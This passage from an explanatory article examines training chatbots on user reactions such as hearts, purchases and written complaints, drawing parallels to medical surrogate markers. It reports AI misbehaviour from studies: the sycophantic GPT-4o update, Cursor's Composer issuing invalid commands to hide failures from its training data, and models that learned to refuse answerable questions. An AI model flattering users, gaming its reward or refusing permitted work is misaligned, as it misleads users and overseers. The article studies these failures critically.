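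The researchers then took the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model which revision was better. It chose the one that worked in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. If judges are this unreliable, poor grading may explain some of the disappointing results from training on feedback.

The figures for real complaints are shaky, however. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each revision had fixed the problem by checking it against the complaint, which favours revisions written with the complaint in view. Human annotators agreed with these judgements only weakly (a kappa of 0.24). The evidence is better for a second set of responses, in which the researchers had planted errors and so knew the right answer. Agreement there was 0.81, and feedback raised the larger model's success rate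 from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had to discard about half of the real complaints because they didn't apply to other users. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't shown that the original recipe was bad. Their results come from written complaints, in which users often explain what went wrong. A user who doesn't click the heart gives no explanation, so the case for learning from written feedback doesn't carry over to clicks.

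A purchase seems to be more reliable feedback than a heart, since it costs the user money. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained a shopping assistant on logs from the Chinese retailer JD.com. They kept 7,001 sessions that had ended in a purchase and rewarded the assistant for ranking the purchased item near the top. After training, the assistant ranked that item first in 41% of test sessions, up from 27%.

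The test sessions had also all ended in a purchase. Suppose 1,000 shoppers want something cheap, 1,000 want something expensive, and the old assistant mostly shows expensive products. If 50 of the first group and 400 of the second buy something, 89% of the shoppers in the purchase data want expensive products. An assistant trained on that data will learn to serve the people the old one already served well, and this will look like progress in a test on the same kind of data. The hormone cohorts had a similar gap because they missed many early heart attacks.

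In a second stage of training, Zhang and colleagues did use sessions without a purchase, learning from what dissatisfied shoppers said. But they discarded the cases where a shopper changed the subject or gave up, reasoning that these reveal little about the recommendations. Any one shopper may leave for unrelated reasons, but people who get bad recommendations are presumably more likely to leave, so departures are more informative across the whole group. An A/B test that counted everyone who opened the assistant would include those who left.

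### Would a richer log be enough?

Technology companies know far more about their users than a cancer registry knows about its patients, so they might be able to adjust for everything that matters. Online advertising is a good test of this, because companies have run many randomised experiments on ads and can compare the results with estimates from their observational data.

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analyzed 663 Facebook ad experiments, with a median of 7.3 million users, as if they had been observational studies. Each experiment had randomly chosen which users were eligible to see an ad. The researchers set aside the control group and compared eligible users who had seen the ad with eligible users who hadn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics, including age, interests, recent activity and Facebook's own predictions of how each user would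 respond.

They adjusted using matching, which the insurance-records project had also used, and a newer method called double machine learning. Double machine learning predicts both who sees the ad and who responds, then looks for a relationship between what the two predictions leave unexplained. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which an ad appeared to increase each outcome.

| Type of outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
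|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method still made the ads look three to five times as effective as they were. The relative error was largest for purchases, where the true effect was smallest. One of the three authors worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, which sells the ads and has no obvious interest in showing that ordinary records exaggerate their effect.

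The design of Facebook's ad system causes much of the bias. Each time there is space for an ad, the system holds an auction that considers how likely the user is to respond, so the people who see an ad are often those who would have bought the product anyway. It is as if doctors prescribed a drug mainly to patients they expected to recover. To correct for this bias, analysts would need to know which auctions an ad entered, which it won and whether it appeared on the screen. Platforms typically don't keep all of this data, because storing it for billions of auctions a day would be very expensive.

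Gordon and colleagues therefore describe the failure as more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". In support, they cite a study by Tunuguntla, who built his own system for bidding on ads. The system gave him detailed data on each bid, including a record of how each ad reached a user. With that record, which was more useful than five thousand facts about the user, his observational estimate accurately matched a randomised experiment.

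Chatbot developers have a more realistic chance than advertisers of correcting for who was shown what. A chatbot doesn't usually hold an auction to decide which users get which response, and its developer can store the conversation and the probability of each word. Correcting for who gives feedback is harder, because users decide whether to press the heart, and the log doesn't record why most of them don't.

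## What happened when chatbots were trained on users' reactions?

Several companies have trained a chatbot partly on users' reactions and published what happened. Users gave Meta's chatbot more hearts, as intended, but it also began saying goodbye to people who had just said hello. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days, although it had done well in A/B tests. Some other projects seem to have improved their products by learning from users, mostly from what people wrote or kept rather than from likes.

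### Meta's heart experiment

Han and colleagues chose to use heart reactions partly because they predicted which new users of Meta's chatbot would keep using it. Each 10-point rise in the percentage of first-day responses that got a heart went with 8% higher odds of still being active 8 to 14 days later (odds ratio 1.08). For the same rise in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. Hearts were also common enough to make a large dataset, and their meaning is clear.

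The link between leaving hearts and returning is observational. The analysis adjusted for a few factors, such as how many prompts people wrote on their first day, but people who leave hearts may simply be those who already enjoy chatbots.

The researchers then tested whether their reward model could predict hearts. They took ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, and scored each one's responses to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in A/B tests. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end is good. This shows that the score predicts hearts, but the test didn't examine whether hearts predict anything else.

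Finally, they trained three new versions. All three were rewarded for helpfulness and safety, as scored by models trained on annotators' choices, and two were also rewarded for predicted hearts. The heart reward had a weight of 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one, compared with 0.7 for helpfulness. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

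| | No heart reward | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% confidence interval | – | 0.7% to 18.7% | 18.7% to 37.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because Han and colleagues calculated them as if every prompt were independent. They had assigned users, not prompts, and some users leave many hearts while most leave none. If the margin of error were twice as wide, the 28% increase would still be distinguishable from zero, but the 9.7% increase would not.

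The paper describes the drops in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have an arbitrary zero point, and only the difference between two scores matters in the Bradley-Terry formula. The aggressive version's drop of 0.25 points was noticeable but not dramatic, since it means that an annotator would prefer the original version's response about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%.

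Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The end of the conversation was a confounder because it led to both the goodbye and the heart. After training, the chatbot said goodbye even when nobody was leaving. It answered one greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat, and it answered a user who typed gibberish with repeated farewells. Both heart-trained versions also ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the original.

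But goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. Even if adding "bye" to a message really doubled its chance of a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from the chatbot's tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The researchers also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

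### Did users come back?

Meta trained on predicted hearts to get more hearts, and a randomised test showed that this worked, at least for the aggressive version. No trial overturned Meta's finding as the WHI overturned those of the hormone cohorts. But whether the extra hearts meant that users were better off remains untested. The paper reports no randomised comparison of how many users returned, even though hearts were chosen partly because they were linked with returning.

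Even if that link were entirely causal, we would have little reason to expect more users to return. The aggressive version raised the share of responses that received a heart by 0.028 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.128%. If a 10-point increase raises the odds of returning by 8%, a 0.028-point increase raises them by about 0.02%, which no ordinary A/B test could detect. The new tone or the loss of follow-up questions could easily have had a larger effect, in either direction.

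Another team did run a randomised test of whether users returned. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) compares a chatbot trained on users' behaviour with the version already in use. Each group had about 6,700 users, and the test ran for three weeks. A larger share of users returned to the new chatbot on all four days the experiment recorded, including day 7, when the share was 2.6 percentage points higher (p = 0.0015). The total time users spent in conversation didn't change.

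So training on behaviour can bring more people back, but it is harder to tell whether the training helped them. Users of the new chatbot expressed appreciation about 40% more often and disagreed with it about 16% less often, but there was no clear change in how often they gained an insight (p = 0.40). This pattern could come from a better chatbot or from one that had learned to say what people wanted to hear.

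### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's experience suggests that testing whether users return may not be enough. In April 2025 the company was choosing between several new versions of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four employees who said that users in the A/B tests preferred one version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released that version, which was sycophantic, and then withdrew it.

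OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, fresher data, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

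This attribution is tentative. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment in which it removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs reward. In the newspaper's more definite account, teams at OpenAI examined the update and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Both accounts could be right, since a reward can be harmless at a low weight and cause trouble at a higher one, as in Meta's experiment.

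Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. But the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the favourable A/B tests over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

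OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained, and one showed the chatbot saying that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. It has also promised to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

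The medical parallel is weaker than it may seem, because the randomised tests were favourable. A few days of complaints and the company's own judgement contradicted them. The complaints also had a selection bias, because they came from OpenAI's most vocal users. The update resembles the heart drug vesnarinone, which made patients feel better while more of them died, but nobody measured the update's harm.

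Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. We can't learn much from these cases about the April update, because it was in use for only a few days. The version that replaced it was also sycophantic, according to the article.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more, so the result doesn't show that heavy use is harmful. But it is a reason not to assume that people who keep returning are benefiting.

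### Why training can make a flawed reward worse

A language model changes at every step of training, in whatever direction raises its reward. If part of the reward is mistaken, training will push the model further towards the behavior that part wrongly rewards. Flecainide was a poor choice of drug, but it didn't change during the CAST trial to suppress more abnormal heartbeats.

Suppose users like a little encouragement. One encouraging phrase improves a response and a second helps a little more, but further phrases irritate them. Nearly all the responses in the log contain one encouraging phrase or none, so the reward model learns to add 3 points for each phrase.

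| Encouraging phrases | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Real quality | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

At first, training raises both the score and the quality. Beyond two phrases, the score keeps rising while the quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. At four phrases, the response is no better than with none. Testing the reward model on more responses from the log would not reveal the problem, because the log contains almost none with three or four phrases.

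Drug development can also select for a proxy, though more slowly than chatbot training does. Drug companies may choose among many compounds by their effect on a marker, so the one that reaches patients may be unusually good at changing the marker. But the chosen compound stays the same, so a trial of it remains valid. An A/B test of a chatbot applies only to the version tested, and the next version may be worse if training continues on the same reward.

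*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a flawed reward does not always make responses worse. The effect depends on whether the errors favour particular kinds of response that the language model can produce more of.

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation are from Gao and colleagues (2023). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes their main graph, which plots two scores against how far the language model has moved from its starting point. One score comes from the reward model used in training and the other from a separate reference model, and the gap between them measures over-optimisation. The gap grew with further training and followed a predictable curve, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed over-optimisation, but each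 round helped less than the one before.

Meta's experiment showed at most a little over-optimisation of this kind. The reward model's average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The gap between score and hearts could be due to chance in both cases. The reward model was still fairly good at predicting hearts, and the larger problem was that hearts don't measure helpfulness.

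### How much of the reward is real?

In some more recent experiments quality falls, while in others it just stops improving. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained on medical questions, with a reward based on grading checklists. Its score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, although the training reward kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the test score fell 22 points from its peak. The tests used different questions from the training, so the gap between 31% and 72% may partly reflect their difficulty, but that can't explain the decline.

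Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a plateau instead. They trained small language models from two families, Qwen and Llama, on reward models built from the same two families. As a stand-in for true quality, they used the average score of two larger reward models. They then calculated how much of the improvement in the training reward was not real:

unbacked share = 1 − (gain in true quality) / (gain in training reward).

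If the training reward rises by 2 standard deviations and true quality by 1.2, the unbacked share is 40%. In the experiment, it ranged from 41% to 66%. In one run, quality peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed level while the reward kept rising. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Quality may decline instead if developers loosen that penalty, though it fell by less than a tenth of a standard deviation in the one run where this was tried.

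Large changes in behaviour may not show up in an average. The researchers asked each model 300 ordinary factual questions and about 300 questions about studies, laws, companies and other things that don't exist. An honest model would answer the second kind by saying it can't verify the item.

| Language model | Reward model | Unbacked share | Facts answered correctly | Facts not answered | Details invented |
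|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before training) | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen reward model gave high scores to confident details, so training on it made language models invent them slightly more often. The Llama reward model gave high scores to responses that seemed diligent, such as those explaining how to look something up. Language models trained on it began refusing to answer, even for most questions that have an answer. Measuring only invented details would have made this training look very successful, because the rate for the Qwen language model fell from 83% to 17%.

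Sycophancy did not increase in this experiment. Both reward models failed to penalise responses that agreed with a user's wrong answer, but neither scored them higher than responses that didn't, so training did not encourage them. A reward based on likes would encourage them if users like being agreed with.

These models were much smaller than commercial chatbots. "True quality" was a score from other reward models, although separate judges agreed with it on about 85% of pairs. The reward models were trained on that score, not on users' reactions, so a reward mined from clicks or hearts would have its own biases in addition to those measured here.

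Some remedies helped, including random audits of the responses. When Wang and colleagues audited a response, they replaced its training reward with the true quality score and deducted a fine if the two differed too much. Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones: when they audited 20% of responses instead of 2%, with a tenth of the fine, the share of comparisons the trained model won rose by about 4 percentage points. Developers could do something similar by paying people to assess a random sample of responses during training, though these assessments would have to be better than the reward being checked.

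Updating the reward model is less reliable. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that a reward model trained only on numerical scores was over-optimised within 200 steps in every round, even after each update. A model also trained on written feedback was less prone to over-optimisation.

### A warning from a live product

Nie and colleagues, who work on Meta's role-playing chatbots, saw over-optimisation with real users. Between August 2024 and April 2025 they released eight new versions, and all but version 12 increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. In 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from ordinary users, their reward model scored version 12's response higher than the previous version's, compared with the usual 50–65%. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. With real users, version 12 had practically no effect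 on how often people used the chatbot, and those who used it used it 2.9% less. It also used far more emojis than most other versions.

The team now treats a figure above 65% as a warning sign. The rule is unusual because it means distrusting a new model when its reward looks too good. It is based on a single failure, but the next three versions stayed below 65% and did better.

One of the two measures of success, "engagement depth", has a flaw familiar from medicine. It averages the amount of use only among people who used the chatbot at all during the test. If a new version drives away half of the casual users and has no effect on the keen ones, the average among the remaining users goes up, so the new version seems to have increased engagement. The users were assigned at random, but the comparison leaves out those who stayed away. The other measure, how often people used the chatbot, includes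 everyone and doesn't have this problem.

Version 12's reward came mainly from annotators' preferences. The team had also trained models to predict users' reactions, but judged them unsuitable for direct use in this kind of training. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, and saved it for the final answer, so the models scored long answers above questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. The proportion of positive reactions differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model could predict reactions well by recognising the kind of conversation. The predictions also depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier.

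The first two problems match what happened in the heart experiment, where the chatbot asked fewer questions and said goodbye more. Nie and colleagues kept two predictions, of thumbs-up and of whether the user would continue the conversation, but used them only to help choose good responses as training examples. This limits the damage because the model isn't continually being trained to raise the predicted reaction.

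Some unwanted habits have causes other than the reward. In another experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not affect the score. The chatbot still went from using an average of 0.2 emojis per response to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team concluded that it was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. This is another reason to be cautious about blaming OpenAI's sycophantic update on one reward.

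### Learning from code that people keep

Programmers give a different kind of feedback, because they have to use the code they accept. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If nothing else changed, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with about a fifth fewer interruptions. The acceptance rate alone could be misleading, because a model can raise it by suggesting only the obvious.

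In 2026 the company extended this approach to Composer, a model that edits code on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes collecting users' responses, retraining the model and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the retrained model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The report gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may partly explain the drop in dissatisfied messages.

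Even with this feedback, Composer learned two tricks. In one, it exploited how the developers handled its commands, such as those to read a file. They had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this removed the failures from the data. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. A trial that excluded every patient who dropped out would have the same weakness, and the developers' fix resembles an intention-to-treat analysis.

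Composer's second trick was to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It asked too many because its reward gave questions the wrong value, as did the reward that had taught Meta's chatbot to ask fewer. The developers noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed its reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users, because people who are trying to get work done will object. That is plausible for code, since users can tell whether it runs, but less plausible for a chatbot that flatters people, since the users it misleads may be the most satisfied.

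### Learning from what users say

The most encouraging results come from training on conversations. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Only 1.25% of users' messages contained praise, but 26.5% were new attempts at the same request with feedback, such as a request for more detail. These new attempts are much more common than hearts and show what the user wanted.

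In one method, a language model rewrote the unsatisfactory response using the user's feedback, and training then favoured the rewrite over the original. In the other, the researchers summarised each user's preferences from past conversations, and an existing reward model used the summary to choose among 64 possible responses. Ten people compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's. They preferred the trained model's responses 72.6% of the time for the first method and 74.0% for the second.

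Only some of that improvement came from the feedback itself. An AI judge compared each model's responses with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model won 32.5% of the time, the model trained on rewrites made without the user's feedback won 46.3%, and the model trained on rewrites made with the feedback won 52.0%. So about 14 points of the roughly 20-point gain came from rewriting and training in general, and about 6 came from what the users had said.

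The results also depended on filtering. The researchers used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored lower than the original response, along with other poor examples. Without this filtering, the improvement on the same kind of comparison fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. The filtering may explain why they did better than Liu, Zhang and Choi, who found that rewriting responses in light of users' complaints lowered scores on hard questions. User feedback therefore worked well only when the researchers checked it against another reward.

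Filtering may not always be necessary. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) used a different method to train four models on 14,000 unfiltered WildChat conversations. The models' scores improved on all the tests in the study, which covered both knowledge and following instructions.

Conversations can also be used to train a reward model. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained one on 186,000 examples of feedback extracted from WildChat. It performed as well as conventional reward models, or better, and language models trained with it improved on various tasks. Feedback from more users produced a better reward model, and Jin and colleagues similarly found that data from 1,268 people was more useful than the same amount of data from ten. Including a wide range of users makes the reward less dependent on a few people's tastes, though it can't remove a bias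 that they all share, such as a liking for praise.

All three studies used stored conversations and evaluated the results with benchmarks, AI judges or a small panel. None randomly assigned people to use the trained models in everyday life, so the studies show better answers on tests but not yet that users are better off. Meta's experiment did randomly assign real users, but it measured only whether they left a heart.

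## Can the medical warning signs identify an untrustworthy reward?

The medical warning signs are self-selection, reliance on a marker and, less reliably, a small effect. A team can check a mined reward for all three before training on it. Such checks have exposed faults in reward models, but nobody has shown that they predict which rewards will mislead developers.

### Does the feedback depend on the response?

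Some users give hearts freely and others never do, and some conversations get more of them than others. A team can check how much this matters by training a second model to predict hearts from the user's history, the prompt and the position in the conversation, but not the response. If this model predicts hearts almost as well as the reward model does, the reward model may mostly have learned who gives hearts and when.

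Han and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well their reward model predicted hearts. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen response that got a heart higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Their model reached 0.85. They didn't report the AUROC of a model that wasn't given the response, although they noticed that hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing.

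Suppose companionship chats make up 10% of messages but receive 55% of the hearts. A model that uses only whether a message belongs to such a chat, and nothing about the response's content, would have an AUROC of about 0.73. That is nearly two thirds of the way from chance (0.5) to 0.85.

A high figure for the second model isn't enough to reject a reward, since a bias that affects all responses to a prompt equally often does no harm in training. So the team should also generate two responses to each of many prompts, randomly choose which one to show the user, and check whether the higher-scoring responses get more hearts.

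An experiment by Han and colleagues shows that little is lost by training a reward model on single responses instead of pairs, but it doesn't test for selection bias. They took pairs of responses that annotators had compared, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single responses ranked new pairs with only a 3% drop in accuracy compared with one trained on the full pairs. Because the choice of response was random, the labels couldn't depend on the kind of prompt, as real hearts do.

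Feedback in public chat logs can vary a lot with the situation. Liu and colleagues labelled conversations from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, and found feedback in 58% of users' second messages but in 96% of messages from the fifth onwards. They also found that prompts that led to praise scored above average for quality in WildChat, another chat log, but below average in LMSYS, partly because many of the LMSYS prompts came from people trying to get the chatbot to break its rules. A correction developed on one log could therefore make things worse on another.

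Sometimes a team can repair a fault like this instead of giving up on the reward. Peng and colleagues noticed that users complained when a chatbot rightly refused a request, so they used a language model to find and correct about 572 such cases among their 186,000 examples. The corrections raised the share of test cases in which the reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. They also lowered its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should win, from 97.0% to 72.0%. Meta's team tried to filter similar cases out of the heart data, saw little improvement, and relied on a separate safety reward instead.

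Another possible repair uses a small sample of reliable labels to estimate the error in a much larger set. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) do this for AI-labelled preferences in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. They warn that mixing some human labels into the biased data doesn't generally remove the bias.

### Edits that shouldn't matter

Negative controls are easier to create for text than for patients. A team can edit a response without changing its quality and check whether the score changes. It can also make the same edit to two responses and check that the better one still scores higher.

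Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested ten leading reward models on inputs edited in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. Accuracy fell for all ten models, in some cases to below the 50% that guessing would give. The table shows the results for a reward model the team trained in the usual way.

| Type of question | Accuracy before edits | Accuracy after edits |
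|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% |

One edit revealed an obvious shortcut. In the original maths questions, the correct solution always had its final answer in a box, while the wrong one had it under a heading. Swapping the formats reduced accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%. Some of the other edits are less informative. For example, one added the comment "bad" to every line of the correct code and "good" to every line of the wrong code, but few ordinary responses would contain such comments.

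Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases. On chat questions, the edits reduced its accuracy by 7.9 points instead of 15.3, even though most of the edits weren't paraphrases. Its accuracy on the unedited questions was slightly lower, at 90.5%, but responses chosen by it or written by models trained with it won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with the ordinary reward model. This is some evidence that passing a negative control matters in practice.

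But as with statins and car accidents, a control is useful only if it shares the bias of the main comparison. A control based on typos can't detect a bias towards goodbyes. Han and colleagues did check whether their heart reward favoured long responses, which was a bias they expected. The correlation between score and length was only 0.10, and training changed the average length by 2% at most, but these checks did not detect the bias towards goodbyes.

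They could have checked for that problem by adding "Bye, take care!" to responses in the middle of conversations and seeing whether the scores rose. Another test, which none of these studies tried, is whether the score predicts hearts the user left *before* the response. A response can't cause an earlier heart, just as a flu vaccine can't prevent deaths before it is given. If the score predicts earlier hearts, it partly reflects the user or the conversation.

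### Does the signal track a benefit across A/B tests?

Medical researchers test a surrogate marker by comparing treatment effects on the marker with treatment effects on the real outcome across many trials. A technology company can do the same with its past A/B tests if it knows how each tested change affected the signal, such as hearts, and some independent measure of benefit.

*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) describes such a check at Netflix, using 15 A/B tests that covered 50 new versions. The company wanted to increase plays, but clicks were much easier to study. About 60% of the versions had a statistically significant effect on clicks, compared with 25% for plays. Versions with larger effects on clicks also tended to have larger effects on plays.

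Chance could create a false link of this kind, because a group that happens to contain more keen viewers will have both more clicks and more plays. Chou therefore split the users in each test and compared effects across the two halves, so that the same people didn't supply both numbers. The relationship hardly changed.

*PROXIMA* (2026) reports that in a larger Netflix study of 200 A/B tests and 1,098 versions, predictions from the first 14 days agreed with the outcome after 63 days in 95% of cases. For decisions to launch a new version, precision was 79%, so about a fifth of the launches that the early data supported would have been mistakes. Precision is probably the more useful figure, since most product changes make little difference and it is easy to agree about those.

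Running a larger A/B test doesn't help if the proxy is imperfect, and can make things worse. A larger test is better at detecting a real rise in the proxy (clicks), even one that does nothing for the target (plays). Chou simulated changes that had no effect on the target and counted how often they would pass a test on the proxy. With his settings and a correlation of 0.8 between the true effects on the proxy and the target, the rate comes to about 28% with 1,000 users per group and 45% with 20,000, compared with an intended error rate of 5%.

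The proxy is still useful. Plays were so noisy that decisions based on clicks alone would have been better than decisions based on plays alone, even with 25 million users per group. The best rule combined the two, giving clicks about half of the weight in a test with 5 million users per group and about a tenth with 25 million. A chatbot company could similarly rely on hearts in small tests and shift towards a direct measure of benefit as its tests get larger. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) gives a related method for combining several proxies into one.

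The measure of benefit has to be independent of the reward. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences and usage among the measures in its A/B tests. If a company has trained a chatbot to earn thumbs-up, more thumbs-up in an A/B test will show that the training worked, but not that users benefited.

Meta used ten A/B tests to check its predictions of hearts. The same tests might also have shown whether versions that earned more hearts brought more users back, but Han and colleagues don't report this. Ten tests could have detected only a fairly strong relationship, with a correlation above about 0.63. They also caution that long-term signals, such as whether users return, can be much harder to predict from responses.

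### Benchmark accuracy is a poor substitute

Developers more often judge a reward model with a benchmark, a set of response pairs in which the better response is already known. This takes little time or compute, but accuracy on a benchmark may not predict how good a language model will be after training on the reward.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used several reward models to label preferences, then trained language models on those labels. They found that the reward models' average accuracy on reward benchmarks was not correlated with the trained models' scores on alignment tests, which measure how well a model answers ordinary requests. The table shows three of the reward models and the version of Llama trained with each. The win rate is against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length, and MT-Bench is out of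 10.

| | GRM | FsfairX | INF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 89.0% | 86.7% | 96.6% |
| Accuracy when the better response is longer | 89.9% | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| Accuracy when the better response is shorter | 89.3% | 77.9% | 95.7% |
| Average answer length after training, in characters | 2,193 | 2,368 | 2,201 |
| Win rate after training | 37.5% | 37.8% | 40.6% |
| MT-Bench score after training | 7.45 | 7.64 | 7.42 |

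INF had by far the highest accuracy, but the model trained with it had the lowest MT-Bench score. The researchers also tested modified versions of GRM and FsfairX, for a total of nine rewards. Their published figures for Llama give a correlation of about 0.2 between benchmark accuracy and win rate, and about −0.5 between benchmark accuracy and MT-Bench score. With only nine rewards, several of them closely related, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The results are a reason to be cautious about relying on benchmarks, but they don't prove that accuracy is irrelevant.

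In the rows on length, FsfairX was much less accurate when the better response was the shorter one, and GRM was not. Llama wrote answers 8% longer after training with FsfairX than after training with GRM. So this simple check for bias correctly indicated how the language model's behaviour would differ. But it didn't indicate which version would be better, since the one trained with FsfairX did slightly better on both tests.

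Other studies find that accuracy has some value. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained model in a synthetic experiment, although equally accurate reward models could lead to quite different results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for training. Accuracy was a better guide when developers used the reward model only to pick the best of several finished responses.

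A likely reason is that the benchmark and the training involve different text. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training, a reward model scores only what the language model currently writes, which may be very different from the benchmark's responses. The beta carotene trials had a similar mismatch, since they tested capsules, while the earlier observational studies had looked at people who ate foods such as carrots.

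### How strong is the case for hearts?

In Meta's data, each 10-point rise in the share of first-day responses that got a heart was associated with higher odds of returning (odds ratio 1.08). An E-value shows how easily confounding could explain this association.

The E-value formula needs a relative risk, not an odds ratio. If an outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio is a good approximation. Suppose half of all users return, so that the odds are 1. Raising the odds to 1.08 raises the share who return to 1.08 / 2.08, or 51.9%, which is 1.04 times as many. The square root of 1.08 is also 1.04. Using the more exact figure of 1.039,

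E-value = 1.039 + √(1.039 × 0.039) ≈ 1.24.

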